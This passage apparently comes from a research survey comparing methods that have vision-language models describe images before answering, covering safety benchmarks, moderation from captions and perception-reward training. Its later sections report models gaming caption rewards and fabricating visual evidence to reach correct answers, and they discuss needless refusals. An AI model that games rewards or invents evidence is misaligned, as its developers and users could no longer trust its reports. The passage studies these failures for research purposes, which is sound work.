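One of the published examples suggests that training changed the model's decision more than its description. The user asked how to buy the object in one picture from the website in another. Before training, the model correctly described a pistol and what looked like a marketplace for illicit goods, then listed the steps for buying it. After training, it wrote a similar description but refused. A single example can't show what usually happens, but an experiment with the rewards supports the same conclusion. When the model described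 first, removing the answer reward lowered safety by 6.5 points, while removing the caption reward lowered it by 2.5.

### Notes on risk and usefulness before the decision

Jiang and colleagues' method, ReFrame, replaces a general description with notes about the decision. A small vision-language model reads the image and the request and writes two notes. One records any danger and what the answer must avoid, and the other records the user's harmless goals and the visual details that remain useful. The small model then rewrites the request and decides whether the main model should receive the image.

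Jiang and colleagues tested three main models on SIUO, in which a request and an image can each look harmless but together lead to an unsafe answer. In one example, the user asks for a post saying that walking in the opposite direction is like using a free treadmill, with a picture of an escalator. A model wrote a cheerful post that named the escalator. When reminded to consider hidden risks, it warned about falls. It had recognised the escalator both times, so a plain description of the image would not have supplied what it was missing.

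MOSSBench tests for needless refusal, using harmless requests that models tend to treat as dangerous. An AI judge scored safety and helpfulness out of 100. The table gives safety on SIUO first and helpfulness on MOSSBench second.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.6 / 84.0 | 76.5 / 84.7 | 70.8 / 93.1 |
| Reminder about safety | 84.3 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 84.7 | 83.6 / 92.2 |
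| ECSO | 65.7 / 88.7 | 79.3 / 90.6 | 83.0 / 91.0 |
| ReFrame | 92.1 / 95.9 | 92.5 / 91.7 | 90.8 / 95.8 |

A reminder alone produced more than half of ReFrame's safety gain on SIUO for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-Flash, and a little under half for Gemini-3-Flash. The reminder also made GPT-4.1 less helpful with harmless requests, which suggests that the model became more cautious overall. ECSO made GPT-4.1 slightly less safe on SIUO but more helpful on MOSSBench. A caption may leave out details that make a harmless picture look alarming, as well as real signs of danger.

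ReFrame improved both scores for all three models. When Jiang and colleagues removed the note on risk, safety on SIUO fell sharply. When they removed the note on usefulness, most of the safety gain remained, but the answers became less helpful. These results support asking the model explicitly about both kinds of error before it decides.

The results don't isolate the effect of writing evidence first, however. If the small model finds a danger, it replaces the request with a safe one, such as a question about prevention, and may withhold the image, so the main model answers an easier question. The method also depends on how well the small model reads the image. If it misses a hazard, the rewritten request can still be dangerous, and the main model can't use the image to correct the notes if ReFrame has withheld it.

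### Judging an image from its caption

Social networks checking posts for harmful content can likewise show the image to a model or have a text-only model judge a caption. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested the caption approach on about 3,700 Bluesky posts. Their main judge, Jev, reads text and picks an answer from a fixed list, here "safe" or "unsafe". It received the text of each post and a neutral caption of any image or video. They repeated the test with captions from three different models.

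| Source of the captions | Accuracy | Unsafe posts caught | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.1% | 72.6% | About 11% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 84.0% | 72.9% | About 11% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 86.8% | 82.1% | About 11% |

The last column follows from the reported precision and recall. MiniCPM's captions let Jev catch about 100 more of the roughly 1,100 unsafe posts without flagging a larger share of safe ones. A judge that had only become stricter would have flagged more of both, so this result is better evidence than the SafeCap averages that a description can improve a safety decision by supplying information. The sets of posts differed between captioning models by fewer than 20 posts.

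Overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points, but this understates the improvement on unsafe posts. More than two thirds of the posts were safe, so overall accuracy depended mainly on those.

Past decisions and the choice of judge also affected the results. When Mazzoni and Failla added five similar posts and the past decisions on them, Jev caught 82–87% of unsafe posts, and the gap between the best and worst captions halved. A second judge, Laya, performed far worse with the same captions. Using InternVL's captions and no past decisions, it wrongly flagged about 62% of safe posts. The researchers didn't test the judges with the images, so the remaining errors could come from missing visual details or from poor judgment about what counts as unsafe.

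In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with either a blank image or one unrelated to the question. An AI judge then decided whether each reply treated the image as if it supported the question. The judge assessed 12,000 replies twice, once from captions and once from the images, and reached the same verdict on 97.9% of them.

Agreement fell to 95.5% when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one, such as two chest X-rays. It is hard to tell similar images apart from a short caption. Across all the replies, the judge found 162 failures only when it read captions and 93 only when it saw the images, so captions made the models look slightly worse.

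This close agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, because the same judge could make the same mistake twice. In a separate sample, people found unsupported answers in 24.6% of replies, after weighting, while the caption-reading judge found them in 39.0%. The relevant visual details were also easier to put into words than in many safety decisions. A caption such as "a chest X-ray" is enough to reject an answer about a street sign, but a caption used to assess a clear liquid must mention the open can beside it.

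Having a model write more doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify unsafe images with either a label alone or a label and an explanation. Both versions averaged about 89% accuracy across six tests, but the explanations made the model nearly five times slower. This is only indirect evidence about describing an image first, because an explanation that comes after the label can't affect it.

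### The cost of each kind of error

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often a model declines to answer a question when the image does support an answer. This makes the trade-off between the two errors unusually clear, although their test concerned missing evidence rather than physical danger. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Answered despite a blank or wrong image | Declined despite the right image |
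|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain when appropriate | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Check first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Special training (one run) | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Checking the evidence first almost eliminated unsupported answers, but it also made the model decline most valid questions. This method would have ranked best on a test that used only blank and wrong images.

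The special training paired each question with its right image, a blank image and two wrong images, and taught the model to answer only when shown the right one. In a control, the researchers instead taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images, and it still gave unsupported answers 77.3% of the time. The model apparently needed more than practice at refusing; it needed examples in which only the image determined whether to answer. In a larger test of this model, the share of valid questions it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs of the full method.

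Asking for a short answer can also do harm. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained model to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. Answering directly avoids mistakes in a description, but it may leave the model no room to point out that something is wrong with the image.

Which method is best depends on how common each kind of image is and how much each error costs. Let *m* be the rate of unsupported answers when the image is blank or wrong, and *d* the rate of needless declines when it is right. If a share *s* of images are blank or wrong, and an unsupported answer is *k* times as costly as a needless decline, the average cost is:

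$$\text{cost} = k\,s\,m + (1-s)\,d$$

With the rates in the table, the instruction to abstain is better than no instruction when *k* is greater than 0.97 × (1 − s)/s. If half of all images are blank or wrong, this holds whenever an unsupported answer is at least as bad as a needless decline. If only one image in a hundred is blank or wrong, an unsupported answer has to be about 96 times as bad. Checking the evidence first is better than the instruction to abstain only if an unsupported answer is more than 530 times as bad.

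The same calculation applies to hazards if *m* is the rate of unsafe help and *d* is the rate of needless refusal. Dangerous requests often make up a far larger share of a benchmark than of ordinary use. A cautious procedure can therefore look better on a benchmark than it would to users, unless the hazard is serious enough to justify hundreds of needless refusals.

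## Training experiments: rewarding accurate descriptions

The performance losses in earlier experiments could come from describing first itself, or from models never having learned to do it well. Zhang's pilot favours the second explanation, since chain of thought no longer hurt one model's performance after a small amount of training.

Some recent models answer almost as accurately from their own descriptions as from the image, even without special training. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), four models described images without seeing the questions, then answered from their descriptions alone. Their accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower on average than when they answered from the image. The descriptions apparently captured most of what these models could use in the images. They could still have omitted details that the models can't interpret, because such details would hurt accuracy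 under both procedures and so wouldn't widen the gap.

Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that this often doesn't check whether the model perceived the image correctly. A model can misdescribe a picture, answer correctly by luck and receive the full reward. Several groups have therefore added rewards for perceiving or describing the image accurately.

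### Long reasoning and misread images

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on vision, it ended more than 2 points below its peak. GPT-5 attributed 55% of one model's (Vision-R1's) wrong answers to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic.

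Tian and colleagues estimate that stopping the model earlier could have prevented about 32% of the perception errors. This estimate is generous because it counts an error as recoverable if the model was right at any interruption, and a model with many attempts will sometimes guess correctly. With only four stopping points, 15.4% of the errors were recoverable, and no single point accounted for more than 8.8%.

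The models also paid less attention to the image as they wrote, which the researchers call visual forgetting. Showing the image again at four points during the reasoning modestly raised average accuracy, by about 1.5 points. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" raised it by only 0.6 points.

### Checking perception in the middle of a reply

Tian and colleagues then developed a training method called vision-anchored policy optimisation (VAPO). GPT-5 writes ten true and ten false statements about each training image without seeing the question. The model being trained writes five replies to each question. The training program cuts each reply at 20 random points, adds one of the statements at each cut, and has the model judge whether that statement is true, answering "yes" or "no".

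For the bench photo, the program might cut a reply after "The user wants to dilute the liquid" and add "The red can is closed." The model would then judge that statement, given the image and its unfinished reply. The checks use copies of the unfinished reply, so the statements never become part of the original reply.

The perception reward is a weighted average of the scores on these checks:

$$R_{\text{perception}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

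Here *s*ₖ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, *a*ₖ is the position of the cut, and *T* is the length of the reply. A check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \times [\text{answer correct}] \times R_{\text{perception}}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without this condition, a model might learn to write trivially short reasoning that passes the checks easily but leads to wrong answers.

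Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the statements less and less accurately as its reasoning went on, until it scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. After training, its score stayed near 0.9 throughout. But that score partly reflects practice at this exact task, and the abrupt question in the middle of its reasoning may have lowered the untrained model's score. Other benchmarks are a better test of whether its perception improved.

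### Gains on maths and vision tests

The fairest comparison is with a model that had the same training but no perception checks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Answer-only training | VAPO | Gain over answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (maths) | 40.7 | 48.2 | 53.3 | +5.1 |
| MathVision (maths) | 23.2 | 26.1 | 31.9 | +5.8 |
| LogicVista (logic) | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 52.7 | 56.6 | 60.2 | +3.6 |
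| MMStar (vision-heavy) | 54.9 | 58.9 | 63.0 | +4.1 |
| HallusionBench (vision-heavy) | 50.0 | 53.2 | 57.4 | +4.2 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that VAPO helps most on vision-heavy tests. They base this on its lead over the best earlier model trained by other groups, which was 3.2 points on general tests and 2.0 on maths and logic. Against their own control, however, the average gain was larger on the six maths and logic tests (5.0 points) than on the four general ones (3.5). Better perception probably helps with maths too, because a model has to read a diagram before it can reason about it.

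In a smaller experiment with 5,000 examples, using five statements per image as checks raised the average score by 2.0 points over answer-only training, while turning the same number of statements into ordinary training questions raised it by only 0.3. The gain therefore didn't come from extra data alone.

It is less clear that VAPO works by preventing visual forgetting. If it did, questions with long replies should benefit most. But when the researchers increased the number of checks from 1 to 20, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on questions with short replies and 4.5 points on questions with long replies. In another small experiment, placing every check in the first 60% of the reply gave an average of 51.8, compared with 52.5 for random placement and 49.0 for no checks. Much of the benefit may come from better perception in general.

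VAPO has no description step, so it can't show whether describing an image first helps. It does suggest that training can reduce how much a model's perception worsens when it writes at length. Half the statements are false, so the model also practises rejecting false claims, but Tian and colleagues didn't test it against false claims in a user's message.

### Training a model to caption before it reasons

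In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a detailed caption, then reason, then answer. The caption earns a reward if the language part of the model answers the question correctly when given the caption but not the image. This reward has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the final answer.

The researchers separated the effect of the caption from the effect of rewarding it. They trained on chart questions for the two maths tests in the table and on questions about everyday scenes for the other two.

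| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Reason, answer | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| Caption, reason, answer | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| Caption, reason, answer, with caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Training a model to write a caption before reasoning raised its scores on every test, by 2.7 to 6.2 points over training it to reason alone. Rewarding accurate captions added another 1.8 to 2.5 points. But the baseline was weak, since training to reason without a caption barely improved the model. Xia and colleagues found that the model trained this way often wrote short, useless reasoning, and captions may have helped partly by preventing this.

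The gain also depended on the penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes for moving too far from the original model. With a common fixed penalty, captioning with the caption reward scored 60.9 on MathVista, 1.9 points above reasoning alone. When the penalty gradually shrank during training, the difference was 5.0 points.

Another group, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), got less favourable results. In *Vision-SR1*, they report that Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 35.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B without the extra training. Both models scored about 27% on HallusionBench, which has yes-or-no questions, so they may often have failed to give a usable answer. The lower average still raises doubt about how well the original gains carry over to other tests and prompts.

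### Descriptions that can replace the image

Vision-SR1, the method that Li and colleagues developed, also rewards captions that lead to correct answers. The model first describes the image, reasons and answers with the image available. It then answers again from the question and its own description alone. With *c* for the description, *q* for the question and *a*\* for the correct answer, the description's reward is:

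$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer from } (c,q) \text{ is } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training handles this reward separately from the reward for the first answer, so that the model gets a distinct signal about each.

Vision-SR1 scored higher than answer-only training on the same 47,000 examples. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the scores were 48.8 versus 47.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 52.2 versus 50.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 49.5 versus 46.0 for MiMo-VL-7B. Nearly half of MiMo's gain came from one test of estimating numbers and quantities. The answer-only models also neither wrote a separate description nor were rewarded for one, so the comparison changes two things at once.

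Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test of grounding, ViLP, which pairs questions with images that either fit or contradict the answer the text alone suggests. Vision-SR1 raised ViLP scores by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.1 for MiMo, so the models relied only slightly less on the text to guess the answer.

Neither study compared describing first with a model that had the same reinforcement learning but answered directly. Their main controls reasoned in words before answering. The results therefore support describing before reasoning over reasoning alone, but they don't show that describing first beats answering directly. SafeCap does allow a comparison with direct answers from untrained models. After training, one instruction-tuned model matched that baseline and the other remained below it.

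### Bringing the image back while the model reasons

Another remedy is to give the image more influence later in the reasoning, whatever the model has already written. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) first removed the image partway through a 72-billion-parameter model's reasoning on maths questions that it couldn't answer from text alone. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered it by about 20 points.

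They interpret the small loss as over-reliance on text, but it could also mean that the description already contained most of the information the model needed. A good description should make the image less necessary, so the test can't show whether the model had already described the relevant evidence or was ignoring the image. Zhang's image swaps are more informative because the new image contradicts the text.

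The method brings the image back midway through the reasoning, with a sentence such as "Let me see the image again". In the training examples, the model writes a new caption at that point. When the trained model is used, the system compresses the image's tokens and inserts them again. In one example, a model first counted objects by shape alone. On the second look, it described each object's attributes and corrected its count.

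Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 33.9 on three maths benchmarks before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning data raised this to 38.3, and the full method raised it to 43.2. Showing the image again only during training gave 41.4, and showing it again only in use gave 41.0. Zhang found almost no benefit from showing untrained models the image again after short reasoning. The longer reasoning and the fresh caption may explain the difference, but the tests covered only maths.

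Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, don't show the image again. They add three rewards to the one for a correct answer:

- mentioning visual keywords from a prepared list, with more credit for mentions near the end
- keeping attention to the image from falling during the reply
- directing that attention to regions relevant to the question

Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 52.4 over seven benchmarks before training, 54.8 after answer-only training and 57.6 after training with all three rewards. With all three rewards, it scored 5.3 points higher on MathVista than with answer-only training, but only 1.1 points higher on RealWorldQA, a test of detail in everyday scenes. Removing any one reward lowered the average by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

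Tian and colleagues had less success with rewarding attention. When they replaced their perception checks with a reward for attending to the image, the model averaged 51.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for answer-only training and 56.0 for VAPO. Chen and colleagues' version may have worked better because it rewards the model for attending to relevant regions as well as for sustaining its attention.

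### Descriptions that earn a reward without being true

A reward based on the answer measures whether a description is useful, which is not the same as accurate. Suppose the training question for the first bench photo is "Is it safe to add vinegar to this bottle?" and the correct answer is "no". These three captions could all earn the full reward under Vision-SR1:

- "An unlabelled bottle stands beside an open can of drain cleaner." (true)
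- "The bottle has a skull-and-crossbones sticker." (false)
- "It would not be safe to add vinegar." (the answer itself)

A false reading of a chart rarely leads to the right number, so describing the image accurately is often the easiest way to earn the reward when a question has many possible answers. A false description leads to the right answer much more often if there are only two. Many safety decisions are a choice between helping and refusing, so this type of reward is weakest for safety, where accurate descriptions matter most. SafeCap's caption reward has the same weakness.

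| Method | What training favours | How a bad description could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Visionary-R1 | Captions that let a text-only reader answer correctly | An invented detail implies the right answer |
| Vision-SR1 | Descriptions that let the model answer correctly without the image | An invented detail implies the answer, or the description states it |
| VAPO | Correct judgments of separate statements, plus a correct answer | The reply contains false sentences that no check covers |
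| Take-along conditioning | Imitation of reasoning that ended in a correct answer | False reasoning reaches the right answer by luck |
| Remember-R1 | Keywords and sustained attention, plus a correct answer | A false sentence contains the right keyword |

In Remember-R1, "The drain cleaner is sealed" would earn credit for the keyword "drain cleaner" even if the can is open. The attention reward compares attention to the image at the end of the reply with attention at the beginning, so a model could also raise the reward by attending less to the image at the start. Chen and colleagues don't report a test for either problem.

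Xia and colleagues saw a model game the caption reward during training. With a weaker penalty for changing the model, it wrote a short chain of reasoning in the space for the caption and left the reasoning section empty. They instructed the text-only reader to reply "Hacking Sample" if a caption contained answers, explanations or conclusions, which would cost the caption its reward. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which a separate model checks for leaked answers:

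$$\text{caption reward} = (1 - \text{leak}) \times \text{rate of correct answers with the caption}$$

If the checker finds the answer in the caption, the leak term is 1, which cancels the reward. Both filters could catch the caption about vinegar. They could not catch the one about the sticker because they don't compare the caption with the image.

Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly after writing a description from which Gemini-2.5-Flash could not work out the answer. Their description reward lowered the simple average of this rate over seven benchmarks from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3B model and left it at 8.7% for the 7B model. (The averages in the paper are higher, perhaps because it weights the benchmarks differently.) So the reward did little to reduce how often the models answered correctly after an inadequate description. The measure also misses false descriptions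 that lead to the right answer and descriptions that give the answer away, since Gemini can answer from both.

VAPO is harder to game in this way because GPT-5 writes the statements without seeing the question. When Tian and colleagues used statements related to the question, the average score fell from 52.5 to 50.6, perhaps because the model could judge them from its own reasoning without checking the image. Removing the requirement for a correct final answer made little difference, and gradually relaxing it gave a score of 52.3, so there was little sign that the model passed the checks at the expense of correct answers.

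*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a useful falsehood, in which a trained model answered a chart question correctly but made up the visual evidence. The paper calls this evidence hacking and studies it in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that include visual safety questions.

One response is to check the text against the image or a trusted account of it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) presents Perceval, a method that identifies the words that contribute to a hallucination and penalises only those, so a false phrase isn't rewarded just because the rest of the reply is good. The survey of reward hacking describes PEARL, which skips a training update when the model has misperceived the image. These methods target accuracy more directly, but they depend on a checker that can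 also misread the image.

### Scoring the description and the answer separately

A correct description helps only if the model uses it, so a single accuracy score can't show whether training improved the description or the model's use of it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) measures the two separately on maths problems that put all the information about the figure in the image. Gemini-3-Flash first listed the visual facts relevant to each problem. The researchers then counted how many of those facts a model stated correctly, and how many of the correctly stated facts it used faithfully.

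| Model | Facts stated correctly | Stated facts used faithfully | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 41.4% |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% |

Vision-SR1, which rewards descriptions, stated more facts correctly but used a smaller share of them. Vision-R1 both stated and used about 38% of all relevant facts, and Vision-SR1 about 37% (the product of the first two columns), so better descriptions brought almost no improvement in the answers. Zhang found a more extreme case in Molmo-7B-D, which often wrote a true relation and then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

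Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that these scores are imperfect because a grader can reject a description that was adequate for the question. They therefore also report answer accuracy after correct descriptions, which isolates cases where the model had good evidence but failed to use it.

Training can also reward the two steps separately. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) break a reference response into individual propositions and grade a model's reply for visual faithfulness, consistent reasoning and following instructions. Their method outperformed answer-only training, with the largest gains on knowledge questions and visually grounded reasoning. For the bench photo, such a reward could give credit for mentioning the open can and separate credit for concluding that the liquid might be corrosive. A model that invented a warning sticker and then refused would no longer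 score as well as one that correctly described the can.
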